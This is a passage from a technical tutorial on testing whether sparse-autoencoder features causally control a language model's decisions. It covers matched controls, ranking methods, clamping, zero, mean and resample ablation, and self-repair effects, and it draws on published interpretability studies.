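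Matching on activity alone may not be enough. The same study tested features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations. At the final position, these features moved the margin by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.24 for random active features. But they were active far more often, with a median frequency of 58%, compared with about 0.13% for the random features. They corrected only five answers in 3,650 edits, not detectably more than random features did. Good controls would match the candidates in how often they are active and in the size of the edit.

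A comparison with controls can give different results in different layers. Cho and colleagues compared single-word features with size-matched random ones and found a significant difference in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, but in only 9 of 26 layers of Gemma-3-1B with SAEs from the same family. With another family of SAEs, the difference was significant in 18 of 25 layers of that model.

The model must also still answer in the expected form after an edit. Suppose that after a strong edit "vulnerable" scores 1, "safe" scores 0 and "the" scores 12. The margin between "vulnerable" and "safe" is positive, but the model is no longer giving a verdict. Tiwari and colleagues interpret flips only when the output remains "True" or "False". They also report how much of the activation an edit removes and how far it shifts the probabilities of all possible next words.

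This check would miss a model that answers "vulnerable" to everything after the edit. Testing the edited model on sound functions would partly expose this problem, and testing it on unrelated questions would expose more. If the edit also makes the model call a locked door "vulnerable", the feature probably promotes the word. Asking the model to answer "yes" or "no", or "A" or "B", can also separate the verdict from the word that expresses it.

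Finally, the experimenter should run the model on the SAE's reconstruction with no feature edited, and count how many verdicts change. Similarity between the reconstruction and the original activation is a poor substitute, because it does not show whether the verdict depends on the missing part. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the average cosine similarity was 0.89, where 1 means identical direction, and the normalised squared error was 0.21. This test is useful even for experimenters who leave the reconstruction error in place when they edit, as Tiwari and colleagues and Nourbakhsh and colleagues do, because many changed verdicts would mean that the SAE does not capture something the verdict depends on.

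### Four ways to rank candidates

Testing every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 on many inputs would take too much compute, so researchers first rank the features by a score that takes less. In the table, g is the gradient of the margin, a list of numbers that shows how fast the margin changes along each dimension of the activation. The last column assumes 200 prompts and one edited position.

| Ranking | Score for a feature with direction d and strength z | Runs of the model |
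|---|---|---|
| Difference in activation | average z on one group of inputs minus average z on the other, often divided by its spread | 200 forward |
| Alignment with a probe | w · d, where w is the probe's list of weights | 200 forward, to train the probe |
| Gradient attribution for ablation | average of −z(d · g) | 200 forward and 200 backward |
| Measured effect | average margin after the edit minus average margin before | up to about 3.3 million forward |

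Ranking by difference in activation is the usual starting point. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes it as one of two main ways to find features for steering, along with searching for features with suitable automatic descriptions. The score shows which features distinguish the groups but not what later layers do with them. It can also be high for features that track something that happens to accompany the flaw, such as length or a particular function name. Because of feature splitting, a short list of top scorers may omit other fragments of the same concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking only the top scorers is suboptimal for steering across several methods and tasks, and suggests adding features whose directions resemble a probe's.

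Probe alignment has a different weakness, which is that a feature can point along the probe's direction but rarely be active. The probe's direction may also be somewhat arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights. All of them reached at least 98% training accuracy, but the 30 features with the largest weights differed greatly. The overlap with the unpenalised probe's list (shared features divided by all features on either list) was 0.62 with a weak penalty and 0.07 with the strongest. The choice of penalty could therefore change almost the entire set of features chosen for testing while barely affecting training accuracy.

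Gradient attribution measures the model's actual response to a very small edit and extrapolates in a straight line. In the redundant toy verdict, m = −1 + 3 max(f₁, f₂), the margin is 2.6 when f₁ = 1.2 and f₂ = 1. Near this point the margin rises by 3 per unit of f₁, so the gradient predicts that ablating f₁ will lower it by 3.6 and flip the verdict. But ablating f₁ makes f₂ the maximum, so the margin falls only to 2. The gradient for f₂ is zero, so f₂ ranks last even though it can sustain the verdict without f₁.

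Guo and colleagues measured where the gradient's straight-line estimate stops being reliable in real models. For small steering steps, the estimate matched the measured effect almost exactly. When they scaled the step to a feature's maximum observed activation, the estimate still had the right direction for nearly all features. At five times that scale, it was wrong by more than half its own size for most of them. Direct logit attribution, a related method that needs less compute, multiplies a feature's strength by how far its direction points towards one answer's output score and away from the other's. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used it to narrow their shortlist. It ignores what later layers do with a feature, so it can miss features that act only through those layers.

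Measuring a feature's effect directly avoids extrapolation, but it takes more compute, and the result applies only to the edit, prompts and strength used. Testing features one at a time also misses redundant ones, for the reasons given in the toy example. A reasonable compromise is to shortlist features by gradient attribution, add some that rank highly by activation difference, and measure the effect of each on the discovery data. The features that pass this step then go to the final test.

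### Why good predictors are often poor controls

In Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated features that detect something in the text from features that affect the output. For each feature, they listed the 20 output tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the probability and rank of a token on the list.

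They scored 100 random features per layer. In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, and strong steering with it produced the word "school" over and over. A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced coherent sentences about hair.

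Arad and colleagues report that steering worked two to three times better after they removed features with low output scores. That figure compares their results with other researchers' published results for SAE steering on the same benchmark. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the improvement was 1.9-fold in one layer and 1.2-fold in another, which is smaller but still useful.

These scores suit the task of making a model write about a topic, which differs somewhat from deciding whether to report a finding. An input feature for an unsafe copying function may supply evidence that later layers turn into a decision, while an output feature for "vulnerable" may make that word more likely regardless of the code. Choosing by output score alone would favour the output feature, although the input feature may matter more to how the model reaches its judgement. A feature's effect on the margin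 across matched pairs is more relevant than its effect after a neutral prompt.

Features that are easy to describe are not much better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs for three models and compared how interpretable their features were with how well they steered. The rank correlation was about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about 53% on average over selection by output score, and steering performance no longer correlated with interpretability.

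Guo and colleagues made the most direct comparison of rankings, using four models and eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and subtracting numbers. They tested how well a linear probe and the gradient each predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the score of the right answer. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient was right in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it predicted no change for every feature that was inactive at the position it read, and those predictions counted as wrong.

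The probe also exaggerated the effect of steering, typically implying one 22 to 36 times the size of the gradient's estimate. Guo and colleagues added a comparison after seeing their aggregate results. In it, feature sets chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights, for every model and task. But these are effects on a continuous score, and a larger effect does not guarantee a flipped verdict.

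Starting margins help explain why flips can be so rare. In the multiple-choice study, SAE features predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. Nourbakhsh and colleagues then discarded features that tracked the answer letter, the template, the order of options or the topic and length of the text, and reduced more than 81,000 candidates to 55. Across the question and options, 41,280 edits to these features corrected 35 answers and made 36 correct answers wrong. The edits moved the margin by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.15 for random active features. At the final position, the selected features moved the margin less than the random ones. On 52% of all test items, the 1B model gave a wrong answer a probability of at least 70%, which puts the margin at −0.85 or lower, so a typical edit to one feature could not have corrected those answers.

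A feature that predicts a behaviour sometimes responds to something else, such as particular tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, this alone significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, although the lower threshold for counting an effect was fairly lenient.

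Google's Gemini 3 Pro tested 248 of the remaining features by writing non-reasoning text that activated a feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test was strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and few features for any abstract concept might survive such a search. The result is good evidence against the label "reasoning feature", but it does not show that the features are irrelevant to reasoning. The abstract describes the effect of steering as minimal, yet amplifying one of the three features tested reduced accuracy on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. That drop could reflect general damage to the model, which the experiment could not rule out because it had no control features.

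The token test is easy to adapt to code. If a "vulnerable code" feature activates when someone adds the name of an unsafe function to a comment in a sound program, it probably responds to the name. The feature may still influence the verdict, but flipping the verdict by changing the feature would show that the model reacts to a familiar name, not that the feature controls how the model detects flaws.

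Features that predict a decision sometimes also control it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited camera images to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, or to turn a green light red. The SAE features that responded most to these edits also tended to affect braking in the expected direction when steered. This may be because the features come from the planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path. A language model could have similar features for its verdict about a function.

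## Clamping a feature to a fixed value

An experimenter can test a shortlisted feature by clamping it. For example, they could hold a "missing length check" feature at the strength it usually has on flawed functions, show the model a sound function, and see whether the verdict changes to "vulnerable". The test is easy to run, but its result depends heavily on the strength chosen, the positions clamped and how the experimenter writes the new value into the model.

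### The operation, step by step

The model runs as usual up to the layer with the SAE. The experimenter then does the following:

1. Encode the activation a, which gives a strength z for every feature.
2. Subtract the SAE's reconstruction from a, which gives the reconstruction error e.
3. Replace the chosen feature's strength z with the fixed value c.
4. Decode the changed strengths into a new reconstruction.
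5. Add e back, and let the later layers run on the result.

The old and new activations contain the same bias, the same error and the same contributions from all other features. These cancel, which leaves

new a = a + (c − z)d

where d is the direction of the clamped feature. Templeton and colleagues used this procedure in 2024, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) still follows it.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, a = (1.3, 1.5, 1.6), and the SAE represents it with two active features. The feature under test has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 2. The other has direction (0, 0, 1) and strength 1.5. With a bias of zero, the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6, 1.5) and the error is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Clamping the first feature at 5 changes the reconstruction to (3.0, 4.0, 1.5), and adding the error gives (3.1, 3.9, 1.6). The activation has therefore changed by (1.8, 2.4, 0), which is (5 −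 2) times the feature's direction.

If the decision margin rises by 0.4 per unit along this direction, clamping the feature from 2 to 5 adds 1.2 to the margin. An input with the feature at 4 would gain 0.4, and one with it at 6 would lose 0.4. After the clamp, every input has the feature at 5, so this feature can no longer distinguish flawed functions from sound ones. If the model still distinguishes them, it must be using something else, such as other features, the reconstruction error or other positions.

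Leaving out step 5 can spoil the experiment. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, edited SAE features in three models that write reports on chest X-rays. When they blended the edited reconstruction into the activation, the reports became sharply worse once the reconstruction made up a quarter of the mix. Adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions avoids this because the reconstruction error cancels. They also doubled the strengths of helpful features instead of clamping them. Unlike clamping, doubling cannot switch on a feature that the input did not activate.

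After a feature is clamped at 5, encoding the edited activation again may give a different value, because the encoder has its own learned weights, which can point in a somewhat different direction from d. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) had to push about 3.5 times as far along one feature's direction in Gemma 2 2B as the plain formula implies to reach their target value. Experimenters should therefore encode the edited activation again and report the strength they measure.

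However, an edit that makes the encoder's readings more exact can reproduce the model's normal behavior less faithfully. Che and Li also set 147 features together in Pythia-70M, a very small open model, to test how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. They copied the features' strengths from sentences with singular subjects into matching sentences with plural subjects. The plain formula reproduced 95% of the normal difference in the model's preference for the singular verb. A corrected edit, which made the encoder's readings match the copied strengths almost perfectly, reproduced only 80%. The two edits change the activation differently, and later layers use the activation rather than the encoder's output.

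### Choosing the value

The right value of c depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

| Value of c | What the experimenter can learn |
|---|---|
| Zero, which is ablation | Whether the verdict survives without the feature |
| The feature's strength on the other member of a matched pair | How much of the difference between the two inputs the feature carries |
| A high but ordinary strength, such as the 95th percentile | Whether a strength that occurs on real inputs is enough |
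| Several times the highest observed strength | Whether the direction can move the verdict at all |
| A negative number | Whether pushing against the direction can move the verdict |

The value from a matched pair is the most informative for localisation, because it reproduces a difference that occurs between two real inputs.

### Choosing the positions

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position of every input. This is a strong edit, but it also activates the feature where it would normally be absent, such as on the words of the question. Clamping a feature for missing length checks this way would also erase any information about where in the function the check is missing. *The Culture Within* (2026) instead clamps only at positions after the user's text, so the model processes the prompt without the edit.

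A clamp at a single position can miss most of an effect. Che and Li tested this with a direction for refusing requests, computed from average activations rather than taken from an SAE. Setting it to zero at one layer and one token lowered the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered the rate by 45 points. For the C function, it would make sense to clamp the feature in separate runs at the copying call, the final position and all code tokens. The results would help show whether the feature supplies evidence about the code or acts close to the answer.

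### Raising and lowering

Raising a feature on a sound function tests whether it is sufficient for the model to report a finding, and lowering it on a flawed function tests whether it is necessary. Lowering can fail simply because the feature is already at zero on that input. Templeton and colleagues sometimes used negative values instead, which amounts to pushing in the opposite direction. Their encoder never produces a negative strength, so a negative clamp always takes the feature outside its natural range.

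Che and Li measured both effects as shares of the natural difference between two kinds of input. For a matched pair of functions, the share for raising would be

share = (margin of the sound function after the clamp − its margin before) / (margin of the flawed function − margin of the sound function)

where c is the feature's strength on the flawed function. If the sound function has a margin of −1, the flawed one has +2, and the clamp raises the sound one to −0.7, the share is 0.3/3, or 10%. The share for lowering is the drop in the flawed function's margin after the reverse clamp, divided by the same difference. If one feature were the only carrier of the verdict, both shares would be 1.

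Most of their tests were about a different decision, whether the model answers a question about a film, song, city or basketball player or says that it does not know. They tested two published SAE features, one more active on names the model knows and the other on names it does not know. They also tested a direction for the whole distinction, computed by subtracting the average activation on known names from the average on unknown ones.

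| What Che and Li set | Model | Share for raising | Share for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for verb agreement | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In this table, "raising" means moving the value towards the one on unknown names, even when this weakens the known-name feature. None of the four single-feature effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. In Llama, setting the direction to its value on unknown names was almost enough to make the model decline, but the reverse edit had little effect, which may be because other parts of the model carry the same information or compensate for the edit. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, so testing only one of the two edits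 would have been misleading about both models.

### The code-error feature of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues' 2024 study provides the strongest published case for a single feature that controls something like the decision to report a finding. In the smallest of their three dictionaries, with about a million features, they found one that activated on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python function that adds two numbers. It also activated on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Other code errors activated it too, including division by zero, array overflows, writing to a null pointer and passing a string where a function expects a number. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code.

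They then clamped the feature in both directions. The model had to continue a simulated Python session in which someone defines the addition function and calls it with 1 and 2. When the researchers used correct code and clamped the feature at three times its highest observed strength, the model invented an error message about Python being unable to add two integers. With the misspelled variable, the unedited model correctly predicted an error message about an undefined name. When the researchers clamped the feature at −5 times its highest strength, the model instead predicted 3, the answer the function would have given without the mistake.

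The researchers then added to the prompt the marker that Python displays when it is ready for a new line of input, and again clamped the feature at −5 times its maximum. More surprisingly, the model rewrote the function without the misspelling. Templeton and colleagues describe this behaviour as sensitive to the details of the prompt, but take it as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs.

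An addition feature had a similarly specific effect. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped the feature at five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. General damage would not easily explain this result, because the model coherently described a different program.

The code-error results are far from showing that the decision is localised. They are individual demonstrations on a toy function, with no flip rate over many programs and no comparison with other features under the same clamp. The model was also predicting what Python would print, not judging whether the code contained an error. The researchers suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet has many features for different kinds of errors. Clamping one feature to an extreme value can change the output in both directions even when clamping other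 features would do the same.

### Why ordinary values often do too little

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspected that extreme values were necessary because real inputs activate several related features at once, while a clamp changes only one. Similarly, in the toy example where the verdict is a sum of features, a single feature needs more than 13 times its normal strength to flip the verdict on a sound function.

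An extreme value may also change the output by a route the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes hidden pathways, which are parts of the model that are inactive on natural inputs in a given context but become active and affect behaviour during an intervention. If Templeton and colleagues are right about the missing related features, the clamped feature is a real but small part of the usual mechanism, whereas a feature that works through a hidden pathway may have no role in that mechanism. Since the verdict flips in either case, one way to distinguish them would be to raise the related features together at ordinary strengths, which should flip the verdict only if their absence was the problem.

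Che and Li's work on the unknown-name feature shows how much the value can matter. They first reproduced the published steering result by adding a large multiple of the feature's direction at every token from the name to the end of the prompt. On 400 questions about unknown names, the model declined or admitted ignorance in 79% of its answers, up from 33% without steering. They then clamped the feature only at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions.

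Clamping the feature at about the 95th percentile of its natural strengths raised the share by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Clamping it at the strength that the published steering reaches, which was higher than any the feature had without an edit, raised the share by 12 points. The direction can therefore influence the decision, but the weak effect at an ordinary strength suggests that this feature alone accounts for little of how the model normally decides. Clamps at ordinary values can have large effects, however. When Che and Li set the refusal direction to its average value on refused requests, the refusal rate rose by 29 points.

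A higher value can also change the kind of effect a feature has. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) varied the strength of features whose most activating texts were disclaimers by an AI about itself. Under steering, the outputs switched to another style, a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B. The features' labels described the texts that activated them but not everything they could cause. The switch was clean in Gemma but only partly clean in Qwen, where some outputs had already begun to degenerate.

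Common checks for broken output can miss this degeneration. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which outputs passed the usual tests for loops and abnormal length, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. An experimenter who measures a verdict at a strong clamp should therefore also read some longer outputs. Testing several clamp values is more informative than testing one, and they should include values the feature takes on real inputs.

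### A partial success with chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, used clamping on MedGemma 4B, an open model from Google that answers yes-or-no questions about findings in chest X-rays, such as whether the image shows a collapsed lung. The model's answer sometimes changes when someone rewords the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan call such a change a flip, and their flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer. In most other clamping tests, a flip is a change caused by the clamp.

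Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear flips and compared the SAE features at the final position of the original and reworded questions. Feature 3818 in layer 17, about halfway through the model, showed some of the largest changes. Its strength was 302–386 for questions of the form "Is there evidence of X?" and 0–50 for "Can you see X?". The feature appears to track how formal the question is rather than just the word "evidence", since "Is cardiomegaly present?" gave 312 and "Any evidence of X here?" gave only 68. They say a high strength makes the model more cautious about answering "yes".

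That account probably does not cover every flip. One of their examples goes the other way. The model answers "no" to the casual question "Does this show atelectasis?" and "yes" to the formal question "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

For each of the 158 flips, they clamped feature 3818 on the reworded question to its value on the original, matched question. On average this reversed 45% of the change in the decision margin, but it restored the original answer in only 23 cases (15%). The effect was smallest where rewording had changed the feature least, as expected if the feature were partly causing the flips. On 158 questions whose answers had not flipped, the same procedure moved the margin by only 0.03 on average.

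They then clamped the feature at zero for every input, which turned the result into a possible remedy for the inconsistency.

| Clamped at zero | Questions with a flip |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.6% |
| A control feature of similar average strength | 15.4% |
| Five other features that predict flips, together | 14.1% |
| Feature 3818 | 10.8% |

Clamping feature 3818 reduced the flip rate by 31%, while clamping the other five predictive features together reduced it by 10%. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the same clamp reduced the flip rate by 20%, from 42.4% to 33.8%. It worked best on rewordings that changed the question's formality or how it asked about a finding's presence, and least well on simple synonyms. This pattern fits the interpretation of the feature.

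Feature 3818 is less exceptional than the comparison suggests. Sadanandan and Behzadan had chosen the other five features by how well they predicted flips. When they instead took the five features that changed most under rewording, including 3818, clamping each one reduced the flip rate by 18–31%. These reductions sum to more than 100%, so some of the features must affect the same flips. Sensitivity to wording is thus partly localised in feature 3818, but other features also influence it, and clamping 3818 left more than two thirds of the flips.

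The experiment partly localised the model's sensitivity to wording in feature 3818, but not its decision about what the X-ray shows. Holding the feature at zero hardly changed accuracy, and replacing the image with another patient's then altered 32.4% of the answers, slightly more than the 30.8% before the clamp. If this feature alone carried the verdict that a lung has collapsed, the clamped model would have given the same answer for every image. The model therefore still based many verdicts on the image, using something other than this feature.

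### What follows from a clamp that works, and from one that does not

If clamping a feature flips the model's verdicts, clamping control features has a much smaller effect, and the model still answers sensibly, the result shows that the feature's direction can change the decision at that strength, at those positions and on those inputs. If the feature also reaches that strength on real inputs, the result supports the claim that the feature is sufficient in that context. A flip at several times the feature's maximum on real inputs supports only the claim that the direction can change the decision. Neither result shows that the feature is necessary or that it is the only one carrying the decision.

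If the clamp does nothing, the experimenter should first rule out a faulty edit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which an SAE feature pointed almost opposite to the quantity it was supposed to represent. Switching the feature on pushed the output into a region that the model cuts off at zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero. A push in the other direction would have worked. It helps to try both signs and check the strength actually reached. The clamp may also have shifted the margin between reporting and not reporting without changing the decision.

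Clamping a feature correctly can leave the verdict unchanged even when the feature matters. The verdict may depend on several features jointly or redundantly, as in the toy examples, or the evidence may be at other positions too. To narrow down the explanation, the experimenter can copy the whole activation from the other member of a matched pair. If the verdict still doesn't change, the edit is probably at the wrong layer or position. If it does change, that activation contains what the verdict depends on, and the clamped feature carries too little of it.

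Che and Li made this comparison with the known-name feature, which is stronger when a question uses the common name of something, such as a video game, instead of a rare abbreviation. Using the common name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the rare-name one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so they had the right layer and position. Copying only the feature's strength lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

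## Ablating features

Ablating a feature tests whether a verdict depends on it. If the verdict stays the same, the feature seems to have been unnecessary on that input, but this is not certain. Ablation replaces the feature's strength with another value, and the choice of value can change the verdict. Later parts of the model may also compensate for the loss.

### What to put in the feature's place

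With z for the feature's strength and d for its direction, as before, the three common kinds of ablation are

zero ablation: new a = a − zd

mean ablation: new a = a + (z̄ − z)d

resample ablation: new a = a + (z′ − z)d

where z̄ is the feature's average strength over a reference set of inputs and z′ is its strength on some other input. Each is a clamp at a particular value, and each makes a different comparison. Zero ablation compares the unedited model with one in which the feature is off. Mean ablation compares it with one in which the feature has a typical strength whatever the input, and so carries no information about this input in particular. Resample ablation compares the input with another real input, and experimenters usually repeat it with many other inputs and average the results.

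*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses "resample ablation" for replacing an activation with its value on a randomly drawn input, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses the term when the value comes from the matched partner of the input under test. To see why the difference matters, suppose a feature has strength 5 on a flawed function, 1 on its sound partner, and 3 on average over a balanced set of flawed and sound functions. Each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the decision margin, which starts at +1.2.

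| Strength put in place of 5 | Margin | Verdict | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no edit) | +1.2 | vulnerable | 1 |
| 4 (from another flawed function) | +0.7 | vulnerable | 0.5 |
| 3 (mean) | +0.2 | vulnerable | 0 |
| 1 (from the sound partner) | −0.8 | safe | −1 |
| 0 (zero) | −1.3 | safe | −1.5 |

The last column uses a scale that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) introduced in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. For a matched pair with strengths z and z′, and a replacement value c,

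dose = (2c − z − z′) / (z − z′)

The dose is 1 when nothing changes, 0 halfway between the two members of the pair, and −1 when the feature takes its partner's value. Below −1, the edit is larger than the real difference between the two inputs. With zero ablation, the dose depends on the pair, so the experimenter does not choose it. If the sound partner had strength 4 instead of 1, setting the feature to zero would be a dose of −9. With mean ablation, the dose is close to 0 on average but can be far from 0 for a pair whose members barely differ. The same ablation may therefore give two pairs very different doses, so it would make sense to report the dose along with the flip rate.

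### When zero and the mean disagree

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads, the units in a layer's attention part that each move information between positions. Zero is an arbitrary output for a head, and later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as a constant. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation.

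Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set and preserves what all the inputs share. In Wang and colleagues' task, every sentence repeats one name, and the model needs to detect the repetition. A mean over those sentences would have preserved that signal, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. Similarly, if a reference set of code contained only functions with missing length checks, the mean strength of a "missing length check" feature would be near 5, and mean ablation would remove almost nothing.

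Zero is often a more ordinary value for an SAE feature than for an attention head, because most features are inactive on most tokens. But for a feature that is active on nearly every input, zero is as unusual as it would be for a head.

A small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2b shows how much can depend on this choice. The experimenter trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 12 and looked for features that detect repetition. The test used 2,000 sequences in which token A is followed by token B and A then appears again, so the model should predict B. One feature stood out, and the texts that activated it most suggested that it detects the second occurrence of a recent word. The experimenter then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time to find which one drives the feature.

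| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero ablation makes head 3 look like the source of the feature, but mean ablation doesn't point to any head. The experimenter trusted mean ablation more, because a head never outputs exactly zero in normal use. But the mean came from the same test sequences, which all contain a repetition, so it may have preserved part of what head 3 contributes to all of them. A mean over sequences without repetition would help settle this. Ablating head 6 reduced another feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods, and such agreement is much better evidence that a head drives a feature than an effect under only one method.

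The experimenter also ablated the SAE features that responded most to repetition, several at a time. Before ablation, the model predicted B correctly in about 58% of sequences.

| Features ablated | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 2.6 |
| Top 10 | 4.7 |
| Top 25 | 8.9 |
| Top 50 | 10.1 |
| 50 random features | less than 1 |

The top five features account for only about a quarter of the effect of the top 50, so the model's ability to copy depends on more than a handful of features in this dictionary. The model kept most of its accuracy even with all 50 removed. The exact numbers are uncertain. In two more SAEs, trained from different random starting points, removing the top 50 lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points.

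Whether an effect appears can also depend on the type of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. Under resample ablation, circuits did slightly better on the kind of input used to find them, and the difference was significant in every model. The difference was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. An effect reported from only one type of ablation could therefore come from the replacement values.

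### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues also found one of the first clear cases of self-repair in a language model. Three heads in GPT-2 small, which they called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads that normally do little copying began to copy the name instead. They called these backup name movers. They also found heads that lower the correct name's score, which may keep the model from being too confident.

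Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin between the correct name and the other one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads grew from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ablating only the name movers would therefore suggest that they hardly matter.

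*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, as it completed factual statements rather than sentences with two names. The paper compares two measures of a layer's importance for the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how far the score falls when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

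To see why, McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer once an earlier one was removed. Several late MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's score lowered it less after the ablation. This self-repair, called the Hydra effect, was usually partial, so the ablations still did some damage on average. The model was trained without dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, so self-repair does not require it.

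### Why later parts respond

Some of the response is a side effect of rescaling. Before a language model scores possible next words, it divides the activation by a measure of its overall size. Removing a large contribution can shrink the activation, and the division then enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identified this as one of several causes. It appears to be minor in the cases checked since. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling.

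Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair was already happening before the ablation. They tested true-or-false verdicts about simple facts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that strongly support the correct verdict. Many later neurons respond to the core's signal by pushing the other way. The contribution of such a neuron to the correct verdict is roughly

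contribution = own + γ × dose

where "own" is what it contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is a fixed number. A neuron with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose the core contributes 3 to the margin and a counterweight has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the unedited model the dose is 1 and the counterweight contributes −1, for a total margin of 2. At a dose of 0 the core contributes nothing and the counterweight contributes +0.5. The margin has fallen by 1.5, although the core was contributing 3. No component has switched on or detected a failure, yet the ablation has understated the core's direct contribution by half.

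Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons and other directions whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably to it: 52 were counterweights, and 16 passed on the core's signal in the same direction. This ratio may be unusual because of how they selected the directions. The straight line also predicted the response fairly well at intermediate doses, but not well beyond a dose of −1. Responses to extreme ablations may therefore be a poor guide to the model's normal behaviour.

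Counterweights may not explain every response to ablation. Of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small, seven followed the formula, all of them counterweights, and three remain unexplained. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M, a small open model. As the experimenters removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped. When the experimenters cut only the direct connection from the ten heads to selected later ones, the suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads did not respond. The two kinds of head therefore seem to react to different things.

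### How self-repair misleads a feature test

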